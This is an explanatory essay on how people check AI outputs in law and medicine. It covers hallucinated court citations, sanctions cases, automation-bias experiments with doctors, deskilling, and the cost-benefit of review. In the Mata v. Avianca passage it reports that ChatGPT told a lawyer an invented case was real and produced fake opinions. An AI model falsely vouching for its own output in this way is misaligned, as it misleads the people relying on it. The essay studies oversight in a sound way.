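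Both results are dated, since most of the pooled experiments used AI systems much weaker than today's, and a current model might well solve the business problem. In later work, such as Everett and colleagues' study, help from a model raised doctors' scores more than it did in the trial by Goh and colleagues. But people helped by a model still seem to do worse than the model alone. In Li and colleagues' study, even senior orthopaedic physicians scored lower with the model's help than they would have by copying its first diagnosis.

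The pooled result, which people sometimes cite in support of the professional bodies' division of labour, is that AI helps with writing and hurts with decisions. It supports that division only when people make better decisions than the model. When the model makes better decisions, the same result is an argument for leaving the person out.

### Ability or authority

In 2023, it was sensible to argue that models should draft and people should make the high-stakes decisions because people made them better. That argument is still sensible for decisions that depend on examining a patient or reading a scan, but it already looks weak for diagnosis from written notes. A rule based on ability also has to change whenever the models do, and it would have to apply to people too. If the test is accuracy, it is hard to explain why a tired doctor should be allowed to decide instead of a more accurate model.

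The line could instead rest on authority, the right to settle a matter whether or not one is the best at it. Suppose a model could correctly tell the tenant that she has a 70% chance of winning at the hearing. She might still take the landlord's offer because she can't face another three months of worry, or refuse it because her daughter's school is on the same street. The choice is hers because it is her home, even if the model forecasts the outcome better than she does. Similarly, a law professor who predicts the outcomes of appeals better than the judges do still has no authority to issue a judgment.

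In a lecture described in the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, Posner said of cases so close that they could go either way, "I want a human to flip the coin so we ...". He wants the decision to come from someone inside an institution that other people can criticise and influence. His preference can't be about ability, because nobody is more accurate than anyone else at flipping a coin.

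Models don't have to be given more authority as they improve, but people can choose to give it to them. The American Arbitration Association has developed a platform on which AI decides disputes. Two companies that agree in a contract to accept its decisions have given it a kind of authority, much as they might agree to accept a surveyor's view. A criminal defendant has made no such agreement. Posner and Saran suggest that AI could settle low-stakes disputes where the rules apply mechanically, with human judges able to review the results.

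The main difficulty with relying on human authority is that it can lead to more deaths when the model really is better. If a patient dies because a doctor overruled a correct diagnosis, the family will take little comfort in knowing that a person made the decision. Anyone who defends human authority in such a case needs a reason strong enough to justify the extra deaths. They could claim that people are owed a human decision, but they would have to argue for that claim as well.

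Many decisions don't force this choice, because part of the decision depends on ability and part on authority. The tired man's chance of having cancer is a factual matter, and his doctor should use whatever estimates it best, which may soon be a model if it isn't already. The man should decide, with his doctor's advice, how much risk he will accept to avoid a colonoscopy. The two parts are hard to separate in practice, because a model asked "should I refer this man urgently?" will answer with a recommendation that already contains some weighting of $B$ against $H$. If the doctor accepts it without asking what the man wants, the model's weighting has replaced his, even if its estimate of the risk was perfect.

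## What it costs to check an output

A doctor or solicitor who keeps a decision for herself still has to find out whether what the model told her is true, and that takes time. How much checking an output deserves depends on how likely it is to contain an error, how much harm the error would do if nobody noticed it, and how long it takes to find. If an error has probability $q$ and would do harm $L$ unnoticed, a check that reliably finds it is worth its cost $c$ when

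$$qL>c$$

A solicitor might think that an invented case in a court document would do her as much harm, through apologies, penalties and lost reputation, as losing 50 hours of work. Looking up a citation takes about a minute. On those figures, checking every citation is worthwhile even if only one in 2,000 is fake, so better models won't make the check pointless any time soon. Checking a restaurant's opening time in an email about a staff lunch isn't worth a minute, because a mistake there would do little harm.

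A solicitor who counts only her own losses will check too little, because errors also harm other people. A client can lose a hearing, and the other side's lawyers can spend hours looking for cases that don't exist. In October 2026 a New York federal judge ordered a lawyer to pay nearly $39,000 to the lawyers who had uncovered his false citations, according to Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K*.

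### A brief with twenty citations

Whether to use the model at all is a separate matter. It saves time only if

$$T_{\text{prompt}}+T_{\text{check}}+T_{\text{correct}}<T_{\text{self}}$$

where $T_{\text{self}}$ is the time the solicitor would need to do the work to the same standard without it.

A brief, the written argument that a lawyer files with a court, might contain 20 citations. The times used here are assumptions, and another lawyer would choose different ones. Without a model, the lawyer needs 25 minutes per citation to find the case, read the relevant part and write the passage that uses it, or 500 minutes in all. With a model, she has a complete draft after spending 20 minutes on instructions. For each citation, she then needs one minute to confirm that the case exists, three to compare the quotation with the judgment, and 12 to read enough to see whether the case supports her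 argument.

Say three of the 20 citations are bad. One cites a case that doesn't exist, and the other two cite real cases that don't support the point. Replacing each one takes her the usual 25 minutes.

| What she checks | Total time | Apparent saving | Bad citations left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 20 min | 480 min | 3 |
| Only whether each case exists | 65 min | 435 min | 2 |
| Existence, quotations and meaning | 400 min | 100 min | 0 |

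The model saves time here, but about four-fifths of the saving in the top row comes from skipping the checking and correcting. If there were seven bad citations instead of three, the full check would take up all the time saved. The bottom row is also based on the optimistic assumption that she notices every error she reads.

Some of the time savings in trials may also come from incomplete checking. The law students in the trial by Schwarcz and colleagues worked faster with o1-preview but missed some hallucinations, and their times include only the checking they chose to do.

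The model saves much more time when the solicitor already knows the cases. If she has cited the same eight housing decisions for years, she can check them almost at a glance. If she doesn't know the cases and a full check would take longer than the research itself, it makes more sense to do the research herself. It must be tempting to skip the check and use the draft anyway, because it is already on the screen and looks finished.

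### From easy checks to hard ones

Some parts of a legal document are much easier to check than others. From easiest to hardest:

1. *Whether a case exists.* A search in a legal database usually settles this in a minute, with a yes or a no.
2. *Whether a quotation is accurate.* The solicitor has to open the judgment and find the words. She should also read the sentences around them, in case the judge was describing an argument that he went on to reject.
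3. *What the case stands for.* She has to read enough to separate what the court decided from what it said in passing. She also needs a citator, a service that lists later decisions about a case, to see whether another court has overturned it.
4. *Whether the research is complete.* Nothing on the page tells her which case is missing. She has to run her own searches and stop when they keep returning cases she has already seen.
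5. *Whether the advice is sound.* This depends on the client as well as the law. Even the result may not settle it, because nobody sees what would have happened if the tenant had taken the landlord's offer.

In *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*, written for Free Law Project, a US non-profit that publishes court records, Hicks (2026) matches errors to remedies in much the same order. A free lookup tool catches a fake citation, but catching a weak argument takes "a lawyer who knows the client and the case".

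A medical version of the list might start with whether a drug comes in a 5 mg tablet, then move to whether the patient's record gives that dose and whether a cited trial supports it. The last checks would be whether the summary is complete and whether the treatment suits the patient.

The errors that are easiest to check for aren't necessarily the most harmful. An invented case humiliates the lawyer, but the other side will often find it before it affects the result. A tenant who follows bad advice to refuse a settlement can lose her home without anyone ever identifying the advice as a mistake. A firm that checks only citations won't catch that kind of error.

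### Cases that don't exist

Invented cases are the easiest errors to catch, yet lawyers keep filing them. The best-known example is *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), in which a man sued an airline in New York over an injury. His lawyers used ChatGPT for research because their legal research subscription gave them little access to federal cases. They cited at least six decisions that didn't exist, according to *AI Hallucination Cases*, Damien Charlotin's database of court decisions about hallucinated material. One of the lawyers had asked ChatGPT whether a case was real, and ChatGPT had replied that it was.

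When the airline's lawyers and the court questioned the cases, his lawyers stood by them and filed copies of the opinions, which ChatGPT had also written. Judge P. Kevin Castel found that they had acted in bad faith. He fined them and their firm $5,000 and made them write to their client and to every judge whose name appeared on a fake opinion.

England's leading example, *Ayinde* (2025), began with a homeless man's claim against the London borough of Haringey. His barrister cited five cases that didn't exist. She denied using AI, and the High Court didn't accept her explanation of where they had come from. The court also considered an £89 million claim against a bank, in which a solicitor had relied on his client's legal research and 18 of the 45 citations were to cases that didn't exist. The judges referred lawyers from both cases to their regulators and warned that filing false citations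 could amount to contempt of court.

Robert (2026) reports in *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* that Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, had identified 2,334 cases by 23 November 2026. The number fell from 462 in the first quarter of the year to 435 in the second and 376 in the third, with 117 so far in the fourth. Charlotin attributes the decline mostly to better models and tools, and he considers the total fairly small.

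He is probably right about the direction, but the fall may be smaller than it looks. The database listed 2,184 cases on 10 October, so it grew by 150 in about six weeks, which is more than the 117 it shows for the whole quarter. Some of the additions must be older decisions that Charlotin has only now found, and the latest counts will probably rise in the same way. Even with the fall, 2026 accounts for well over half of the cases in the database. The database also lists only decisions in which a court noticed the problem and discussed it. Once somebody looks, an invented case is much easier to notice than a real one that doesn't support the argument. If models now invent fewer cases but misdescribe as many real ones as before, the count will fall faster than the number of bad citations.

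Vaquill, a company that sells legal data, broke down the database's 1,492 US entries in October 2026. People representing themselves accounted for 885 of them and lawyers for 587. Entries involving lawyers rose from 14 in 2024 to 207 in 2025, and there were 361 in roughly the first nine months of 2026. These counts don't give an error rate, because nobody knows how many filings lawyers wrote with AI.

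The UK has far fewer cases. Matthew Lee's *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (2026) attributes 64% of its 100 confirmed or suspected cases to people without a lawyer and 18% to lawyers or their firms. The rest were mixed or unclear. Lee, a barrister, expected in early 2025 that better technology would largely have solved the problem by now. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism searched judgments and found at least 25 affected cases in England and Wales in 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *England and Wales Courts* (2026). These cases include AI-written witness statements as well as false citations.

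Lawyers can cite AI-invented cases without opening a chatbot. *AI 'hallucinations' in court?* (2026) cites a Guardian report about a senior English prosecutor who cited an invented case that reportedly came from the AI answer at the top of an internet search. Judges have also put false citations in their rulings.

The break-even condition works differently for someone without a lawyer. A tenant facing eviction alone may have no realistic way to write a legal argument herself, so almost any amount of checking still leaves her better off with the model. She can confirm for free that a case exists, but she may have no affordable way to check the later items on the list, starting with what the case stands for.

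In court, the opposing side has a motive to check references. Scientific journals mostly have no such opponent. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Yin, 2026) audited 111 million references in scientific papers and estimated at least 146,932 invented ones in 2025 alone. Journals and preprint moderators caught only a fraction of them. Some of the papers came from PubMed Central, a medical archive, so a doctor who follows a reference in a published article can now find, as a judge can, that the source doesn't exist.

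### When both sides file them

Opposing lawyers also failed to catch false citations in *Withers v. City of Aberdeen*, a Mississippi dispute over a lawyer's fees. The city filed a request for judgment without a trial and a challenge to an accounting, and Withers filed a response. FindLaw reports that all three filings cited cases that didn't exist, and that all four lawyers, two for each side, had signed the filings. The court took the matter up on its own initiative, according to the *Sanctions Order* from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Mississippi.

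On 8 June 2026 Judge Sharion Aycock removed all four lawyers from the case. She also barred the two from out of state from her district's courts for two years, according to the law firm Steptoe. The fines totaled $8,000, according to Mealey's *Judge Boots 4 Lawyers From Case After Both Sides Caught Misusing AI* (2026). Aycock called the case a prime example of the risk of "serving as a rubber-stamp", as quoted by 404 Media. Each side had two signatures, and the second is meant to show that another lawyer has checked the work, but apparently no one had.

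Courts vary a lot in how they respond. In the same month, a federal appeals court suspended two immigration lawyers from practising before it for six months and fined each of them $2,500. In August another federal judge, Jennifer Choe-Groves (2026), let a lawyer off with a warning because he explained what had happened and appreciated how serious it was. A Florida appeals court found at least 46 hallucinations in one lawyer's filings, according to Law360 Pulse's *Fla. Attorney Fined, Referred To Bar For Unapologetic AI Use*. That number makes sense if the lawyer checked none of his citations, since checking even a few would soon have shown him that he had to check the rest.

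Only 158 of Vaquill's 587 entries involving US lawyers recorded a payment of more than a dollar, and the median payment was $3,000. A lawyer who values her time at $300 an hour saves about $1,900 by skipping the checks and corrections in the 20-citation brief. The median payment is less than she would save on two such briefs, and most false citations probably never lead to a payment, so fines of this size can't do much by themselves to make checking worthwhile. Lawyers who check must be motivated mainly by conscience or by the risk of suspension, removal from a case or a judge's criticism in a published opinion.

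### Real cases, wrongly described

In January 2026 a Delaware lawyer filed a brief that he had revised with an AI tool. Five days later, the other side told the court that the brief contained invented citations, quotations and statements of law. He filed a corrected version the next day. As Judge Lori Will (2026) describes in *Kevin Leiske et al. v. Robert Gregory Kidd et al*, the correction removed the quotation marks from the false statements but left the statements in place.

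The corrected brief still cited a real case, *Perconti v. Thornton Oil*, for the claim that fiduciaries (people who must act in someone else's interests, such as company directors) almost always have financial stakes aligned with the businesses they serve. *Perconti* is about using company money for personal benefit and doesn't contain that claim. The lawyer insisted that his citations were real and supported his arguments, and complained that his opponents should have talked to him before going to the court. Will answered that there is "nothing to negotiate or compromise" when a lawyer submits false citations.

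This lawyer knew about hallucinations. He chaired his firm's AI subcommittee, according to Markus Brinsa's *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case*, and the firm's policy required an experienced lawyer to review AI output. More than 200 staff had taken the firm's AI ethics training. The lawyer gave the citation check to a junior lawyer and a paralegal, and filed the brief without verifying the cases himself. In November Will ordered him to pay $2,500. She spared the firm because of its safeguards. Because he had already taken several AI ethics courses and led training himself, she didn't order him to take another.

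The most likely explanation is that deleting quotation marks takes seconds, while finding out what the cases decided means reading them. The deletion also made the error harder to find. Anyone can search a judgment for a quoted sentence and see that it isn't there, but a paraphrase has no exact wording to search for.

In *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*, an Oregon case, the lawyers deleted fake cases but kept the statements of law that those cases had supposedly supported. Vaquill reports that the court called this a coverup. The sum of about $110,000 recorded against the lawyers is the largest for any US lawyer in the database.

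### Research tools built on real law

Companies that sell legal research have long said they can remedy hallucination by grounding the model in their own databases of real cases and statutes. Varun Magesh and colleagues at Stanford tested the leading products in 2024 and published the results the next year as *Hallucination-Free?*. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) notes that the tools hallucinated at rates of 17% to 33%. Magesh and colleagues counted an answer as hallucinated if it was wrong or cited a source that didn't support it, so these rates include errors other than invented cases. Most of the errors take careful reading to find.

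The products and the models behind them have changed a great deal since then, so the old percentages are a poor guide to how often current tools go wrong. The kinds of error seem to have changed less. In an April 2026 case involving a lawyer who had used CoCounsel, an assistant sold by the owner of Westlaw, one of the two main US legal research services, a federal appeals court said that the risk remains even with tools from trusted providers. The database names a tool in 117 of its US entries for lawyers, and Vaquill counts roughly 30 to 40 of those as involving a product made for lawyers. That doesn't show whether such products are safer than ChatGPT, because nobody knows how much lawyers use each of them.

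Harvey, a company that sells AI to law firms, has since tested models on writing whole briefs. Hicks reports that even the strongest sometimes conceded points that the client didn't need to give up, dropped good arguments from earlier filings or relied on decisions that other courts had set aside. The cases they cited were real. Harvey has some interest in showing that general models need help, but one would expect these errors to remain even when models can search a database, because finding a case doesn't show what the client can safely concede.

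### Software that checks citations

Automated checkers can nearly eliminate the errors that are easiest to catch. Free Law Project's software compares every citation in a brief with more than 18 million in its collection and flags those it can't find. Charlotin has built another checker, PelAIkan. Software can also compare a quotation word for word with the judgment, and a citator flags cases that later courts have overturned. These tools cost so little to run that a lawyer has no good excuse for filing an invented case. They also flag some real cases that are missing from their collections, which the lawyer then has to look up elsewhere.

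None of this would have caught the Delaware lawyer's corrected version of *Perconti*, because the case exists and the passage no longer had quotation marks, so there was no quotation to compare. Hicks likewise says that her organisation's own tool doesn't check whether a case supports the argument.

A language model can try to do that part by comparing the judgment with the brief. Models do best at tasks like this, where they are given the source. If such a checker caught 90% of misdescribed cases and wrongly flagged 5% of correctly described ones, it would flag two or three cases in the 20-citation brief. The solicitor would read only those, which would cut her total time from 400 minutes to about 120. But roughly one such brief in five would still contain a misdescribed case.

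Reading the cases that the software didn't flag would take her more than three hours per brief, or about 16 hours for each further error she found. That may be too long for a minor dispute about costs, but well worth it when the brief is a tenant's only defence against eviction. The estimate also depends on the checker making different mistakes from the model that wrote the brief. If the same model does both jobs, it may misread a judgment the same way twice.

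Software that checks citations can't detect a relevant case that the brief never cites. A second model could search for missing authorities, which would probably help, but if it returned a short list, the solicitor couldn't tell whether the search had missed cases or few existed. The choice of which arguments to make is even harder to check against a source. In the tenant's appeal, every case in the brief could be real, correctly quoted and relevant to rent arrears, while the brief omits any mention of the date the landlord's notice arrived.

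## Whether human reviewers catch a model's errors

The time estimates for the 20-citation brief are based on the assumption that a solicitor who reads a misdescribed case will notice the error, but she may miss it. A doctor can likewise read every word of a drafted letter and sign it without noticing a mistake. In experiments, mostly with doctors, reviewers missed many errors.

### Acting on bad advice, and not acting without a prompt

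Automation bias, or trusting a machine's output too readily, takes two forms. People can act on wrong advice, as when a doctor prescribes a blood thinner because software misread a heart tracing. They can also fail to act because nothing prompted them, as when a GP doesn't ask about weight loss because the summary doesn't mention it.

Doctors missed software's errors before language models existed. *Black Box Warning* (2023) describes a study in which clinicians accepted software's mistaken diagnosis of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, in a quarter of cases, and in 10% the mistake led to unnecessary drugs.

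In the best-known experiment, from 2023, Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms (breast X-rays) with the help of suggestions falsely presented as coming from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of how AI affects doctors' reasoning, reports that inexperienced radiologists rated about 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists the figures were 82% and 46%, so experience helped, but even they misjudged most of the mammograms that came with a wrong suggestion.

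Real systems are wrong much less often than the 12 times in 40 in this experiment, and no patient's care depended on the answers. The bias may also have little to do with whether advice comes from a machine. Sánchez describes another experiment, in which the same wrong advice misled physicians about equally whether they thought it came from an AI system or a human expert. A law partner who signs a trainee's letter is presumably at risk of the same bias.

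The clearest evidence that reviewers fail to act without a prompt comes from *Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026). Ten readers from the NHS breast screening programme read 60 mammograms unaided, then again six weeks later with a commercial AI tool that marked suspicious areas. The readers' median detection rate for cancers that the tool failed to mark fell from 71% to 39%. Eye tracking showed that they looked around the images containing these cancers only slightly less, at 0.44 fixations per second instead of 0.47, according to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*. They may have looked at many of the cancers and taken the missing mark as reassurance.

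The readers sometimes overruled the tool, though. On healthy mammograms that it wrongly marked, they cleared the patient 39% of the time, compared with 21% when they read without it. The tool showed a suspicion score beside each mark, and low scores may have reassured them.

Taib and colleagues deliberately included cases that the tool got wrong, which made up 28 of the 60. Its errors are rare in ordinary screening, where AI can improve the overall result. Sánchez reports on a Swedish trial that randomly assigned about 106,000 women to standard screening or to screening in which radiologists used AI. Radiologists using AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 in standard screening, and their reading workload was 44% lower. They may still have missed more of the cancers that the AI missed, but the additional cancers it helped them find outnumbered those.

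### When review adds errors

A reviewer can also change a right answer to a wrong one. Suppose a model errs in a share $e$ of its outputs, the reviewer corrects a share $d$ of those errors, and she wrongly overrules a share $f$ of the outputs that were correct. The error rate after her review is

$$e(1-d)+(1-e)f$$

The left-hand term counts the errors she misses and the right-hand term counts the errors she adds. For a reviewer who corrects half of the model's errors and wrongly overrules 5% of its correct outputs, the results are:

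| Model's error rate | Errors missed | Errors added | Error rate after review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5.0% | 4.5% | 9.5% |
| 2% | 1.0% | 4.9% | 5.9% |

With the weaker model, she barely improves the results. With the stronger one, she nearly triples the number of errors, although she is exactly as good at her job as before. Review reduces the number of errors only when

$$e>\frac{f}{d+f}$$

which for this reviewer means a model that is wrong more than about 9% of the time.

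The 5% is an assumption that suits judgements such as diagnosis. When the solicitor looks up whether a case exists, she will almost never conclude that a real case is fake, so $f$ is close to zero and the check is useful however good the model is. A better model can also lower $d$, because a reviewer who hasn't seen an error for three months may well stop looking for them.

Counting errors also treats them all as equally bad. Suppose a model drafts 1,000 decisions on whether to refer patients urgently, and wrongly tells 20 patients with cancer to wait. The reviewer corrects ten of these mistakes but sends 49 healthy people for unnecessary tests. Errors rise from 20 to 59. But if a missed referral does 32 times as much harm as a needless one, as England's referral threshold implies, the total harm falls from 640 units to 369. At a 2% error rate, this reviewer does more good than harm if the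 errors she corrects are at least five times as serious as those she adds.

The reviewer's mistakes can also be more serious than the model's, for example if she tends to cancel correct urgent referrals because the patient looks well.

### Faulty advice from a language model

Ihsan Qazi and colleagues at Lahore University of Management Sciences tested whether doctors who know about the weaknesses of language models can resist their bad advice. In the summer of 2025 they recruited 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult or ignore recommendations from ChatGPT (running GPT-4o). The researchers inserted serious errors into the recommendations for three of the cases for a randomly chosen half of the physicians.

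The trial appeared in *NEJM AI* in 2026. The preprint, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, reports average scores of 84.9% for physicians offered sound recommendations and 73.3% for those offered some faulty ones. After adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). Only half the cases came with faulty recommendations, so the loss on those was probably nearer 28 points. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, about 70% of the participants consulted ChatGPT at all.

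However, the trial compared bad advice with good advice and had no group without advice. On the three faulty cases, the physicians lost a correct recommendation and also saw a wrong one, and the trial can't separate these effects. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* (2026) describes a simulated study of 223 health professionals that included a baseline without advice, and wrong advice made them significantly less accurate than they were at that baseline. Sánchez also points out that all of Qazi's physicians had taken the course. The training clearly didn't fully protect them from wrong advice, but it may have helped.

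Doctors also miss errors when their whole task is to check a draft. In a 2025 simulation by Biro and colleagues, 20 primary care physicians from the Baltimore and Washington area handled 18 patient messages, each with an AI-written draft reply. According to PCMed Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, four of the drafts contained errors. Epocrates, a medical reference service, reports that 13 to 15 of the 20 physicians didn't adequately correct them.

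That makes $d$ roughly 25% to 35%. If these physicians also spoiled 5% of the good drafts, their review would reduce the number of errors only if the model were wrong in more than about one draft in seven. Nobody reported how many good drafts they spoiled, and the true share may be lower than 5%, since a doctor who leaves most drafts alone has little chance to make them worse. The physicians may also have read less carefully than they would at work, because the patients were imaginary and a faulty reply would harm no one.

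### Shared mistakes

A doctor who agrees with a model's wrong answer might have made the same mistake alone. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) describes a way to estimate how often this happens. Thirteen family doctors in Madrid held 260 spoken consultations with a simulated patient, using deliberately difficult cases. An AI assistant listened to every consultation and suggested diagnoses, but the doctor saw them in only 140 consultations, chosen at random.

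When doctors were shown a wrong main suggestion from the assistant, their first diagnosis matched it in 29 of 51 consultations (57%). When the wrong suggestion was hidden, their diagnosis still matched it in 19 of 47 (40%). Automation bias can't explain those 19 matches, because the doctors never saw the suggestion. Some cases evidently lead doctors and models to the same wrong diagnosis.

After adjustment, showing doctors the wrong suggestion raised their agreement with it by 17 percentage points, but the confidence interval ran from −3 to 37 points, so the study is compatible with a large bias or none. Overall, doctors included the right diagnosis among their top three 74.6% of the time with the assistant and 62.3% without it, though the doctors without it had no reference books or websites. One of the three authors is affiliated with the company that makes the assistant.

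### How the model presents its answer

An explanation might help a doctor notice that a model's answer is wrong, or make the wrong answer more persuasive. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) gave 101 US radiologists 20 published cases with scans. Some worked without a model. The others saw GPT-4's answer as a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a ranked list of five diagnoses, or a single diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

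Radiologists who saw the model's step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those without a model. The gains from the plain diagnosis (5.0 points) and the list (2.5 points) could easily be due to chance. Spitzer and colleagues think the reasoning helped radiologists recognise the model's mistakes, but their figures only partly support this. When the model was wrong, radiologists repeated its wrong diagnosis about 30% of the time with step-by-step reasoning and 25% to 31% of the time with the plain diagnosis, so the reasoning did little to help them reject errors. Some of the gain probably came from GPT-4 being right more often when it wrote out its reasoning (80% of cases, against 75% for the plain diagnosis).

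The list of five diagnoses did much worse. When the first diagnosis on it was wrong, radiologists still adopted it 63% to 80% of the time. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that five named options look like a complete set, so people stop considering anything else. A doctor who asks for a list to keep an open mind may therefore consider fewer diagnoses.

The experiment also gives rough real values for the review formula. With step-by-step reasoning, radiologists rejected about 70% of the model's wrong diagnoses and 6% to 9% of its right ones. The model alone still scored higher than they did, which is possible only if they corrected fewer than about four in ten of its errors. They would have beaten it easily if they had replaced every diagnosis they rightly rejected with the correct one, so they apparently often recognized a wrong diagnosis without knowing the right one. That would still be useful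 in a clinic, because a doctor with doubts can order a test or ask a colleague.

### A trial with no sign of copying

These experiments used written or simulated cases, and most contained far more errors than a doctor would normally see. In *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, Tao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) looked for copying in real consultations. They randomly assigned 2,069 patients at two hospitals in western China to use a chatbot alone before seeing a specialist, to use it with help from staff, or to see the specialist as usual. The chatbot asked about symptoms, suggested diagnoses and tests, and sent the specialist a report. Consultations averaged 3.1 minutes for patients who used the chatbot alone and 4.4 minutes for those who received usual care.

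Tao and colleagues tested whether the 111 specialists had been copying the reports by comparing their notes on patients who had used the chatbot with notes on patients who hadn't. Copying should have made the two sets of notes differ, but a classifier trained to tell them apart did little better than guessing (P = 0.81). The diagnoses, tests and treatment plans, compared separately, didn't differ significantly either.

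This is good evidence against wholesale copying, and it should make people more cautious about applying the laboratory results to ordinary practice. It is weaker evidence that the specialists caught the chatbot's errors. They spent an average of 15 seconds on each report, which is too short for much copying or much checking. If a specialist followed the report only in the few cases where it was wrong, the notes as a whole would hardly change, and the classifier would miss it. Of the 72 specialists who found the chatbot useful for decisions, 63 listed its suggested diagnoses among its most valuable features, which suggests the reports had some influence on their thinking.

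### Losing the skill to check

A reviewer can correct only errors she has the skill to recognise, and she may lose that skill if software does the work every day. The most widely discussed evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The AI marks possible growths on the video and isn't a language model.

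Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that began using an AI tool in late 2021. Doctors there then did colonoscopies with or without the tool, depending on the date. Budzyń and colleagues compared 795 colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the tool arrived with 648 done without it in the three months after. The share in which the doctor found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4% to 22.4% (a drop of 6.0 points, 95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The 19 doctors had been in practice for an average of nearly 28 years.

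A before-and-after comparison can't show that the AI caused the drop. Patients in the later period were slightly younger, which would lower the rate, and more of them were men, which would raise it. The fall remained after adjustment for age and sex, but other differences may have mattered. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, notes that the study didn't report how long doctors spent looking as they withdrew the camera, which strongly affects how much they find. Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London points out in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025) that the total number of colonoscopies, including those with AI, rose from 795 to 1,382, so the doctors may just have been busier or more tired.

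Osmani also doubts that someone with 27 years of experience could lose a skill in three months, and thinks a change of habit is possible. A doctor who is used to waiting for a box to appear on the screen may search less actively when the tool is off. That habit would be easier to reverse than a loss of skill, but a missed adenoma would be just as harmful to the patient. The number of advanced adenomas found per colonoscopy didn't change, so the doctors may mainly have been missing smaller growths.

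A longer study found no such decline. Okumura and colleagues followed doctors at a single centre for three years, comparing more than 4,700 matched colonoscopies. The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* (2025) reports that detection without AI didn't get worse after the tool was introduced, and that doctors who already found many adenomas improved. The study team included developers of the tool, and none of the doctors were beginners, who are most at risk of losing skill. With one observational study on each side, it isn't clear whether AI erodes this skill, and the answer may differ for reviewing a language model's text.

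### Judging before looking

A reviewer who reaches her own conclusion before reading the model's has something to compare it with. Sánchez recommends that doctors list possible diagnoses first and then examine any disagreement, but says that nobody has tested whether this protects against bad advice. The earlier studies of timing don't show whether it does. Doctors in Everett and colleagues' trial did about equally well in either order, and the GPs who benefited from an early list always saw one that contained the right diagnosis. A better test would repeat Qazi's experiment, with its planted errors, and vary whether the physicians answered first.

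Even if it helps for reviewers to judge a case before seeing the model's answer, doing so only exposes errors they wouldn't have made themselves. In Madrid, doctors who couldn't see the assistant's wrong suggestion gave the same wrong answer 40% of the time. In those cases, a doctor who wrote down her diagnosis first would find that the model's answer matched hers, and would probably become more confident in her mistake.

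For some tasks, reviewers also need a long time to form their own judgment before they see the model's output. A solicitor can decide in a few minutes whether she would advise her client to settle, but she has to read a long file before she can decide what belongs in its summary.

### Confidence signals

Software can also flag outputs that may be wrong. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested this in a second trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. Seventy-two AI-trained physicians diagnosed six cases and could consult ChatGPT-5.1's recommendations, three of which contained deliberate errors. A random half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test, and a percentage and a red, amber or green light for each recommendation. The percentage and light were based on the average rating from three language models from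 different families.

Physicians who saw the signals scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). That is a promising result for such a simple intervention, though the trial can't show whether the lights or the general information about accuracy raised the scores.

The signals may have looked better in the study than they would in practice, because the researchers planted the errors in the recommendations and the three rating models had no particular reason to make the same ones. When ChatGPT makes a mistake of its own, other models trained on similar text may make it too and give it a green light. A physician who has learned to trust the lights would then be less likely to catch it.

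### Giving reviewers less to review

A doctor with forty letters to sign in ten minutes has 15 seconds for each, the same time the Chinese specialists spent, and can't be expected to review them carefully. At two minutes each, the letters would take 80 minutes. There is little direct evidence on how much smaller workloads help. In the Madrid study, the assistant seemed to help less when a doctor had just done many consultations, but this result was exploratory and could be due to chance.

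By the review formula, reviewing only the riskiest letters can leave fewer errors than reviewing all of them. Suppose 100 letters contain ten errors, and eight of the errors are in 20 letters that someone can identify in advance, such as those that change a patient's medicines. The reviewer who corrects half of all errors and spoils 5% of good letters would leave 9.5 errors on average if she read all 100. If she read only the 20 risky ones, she would leave 6.6, because she would spoil fewer good letters. If the extra time per letter let her correct three-quarters of the errors she read, she would leave 4.6. The unread letters would still contain two errors, so selective review makes sense only where those errors would do little harm or an audit could catch them later.

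Hospitals also need to measure how the whole system performs, because a doctor who sees one patient at a time can't work out a system's error rate. Sánchez gives the example of software that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Hundreds of US hospitals were already using it when an independent study of 38,455 hospital stays found that it missed two-thirds of sepsis cases and that 88% of its alerts were false alarms.

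Counting how often doctors overrule a system is easier, but the number is hard to interpret. An override rate near zero might mean that doctors accept everything without reading it, or that the system is nearly always right. Sánchez suggests studying these rates alongside clinical audits, and regularly testing how well doctors perform without AI.

### Having the model check the person

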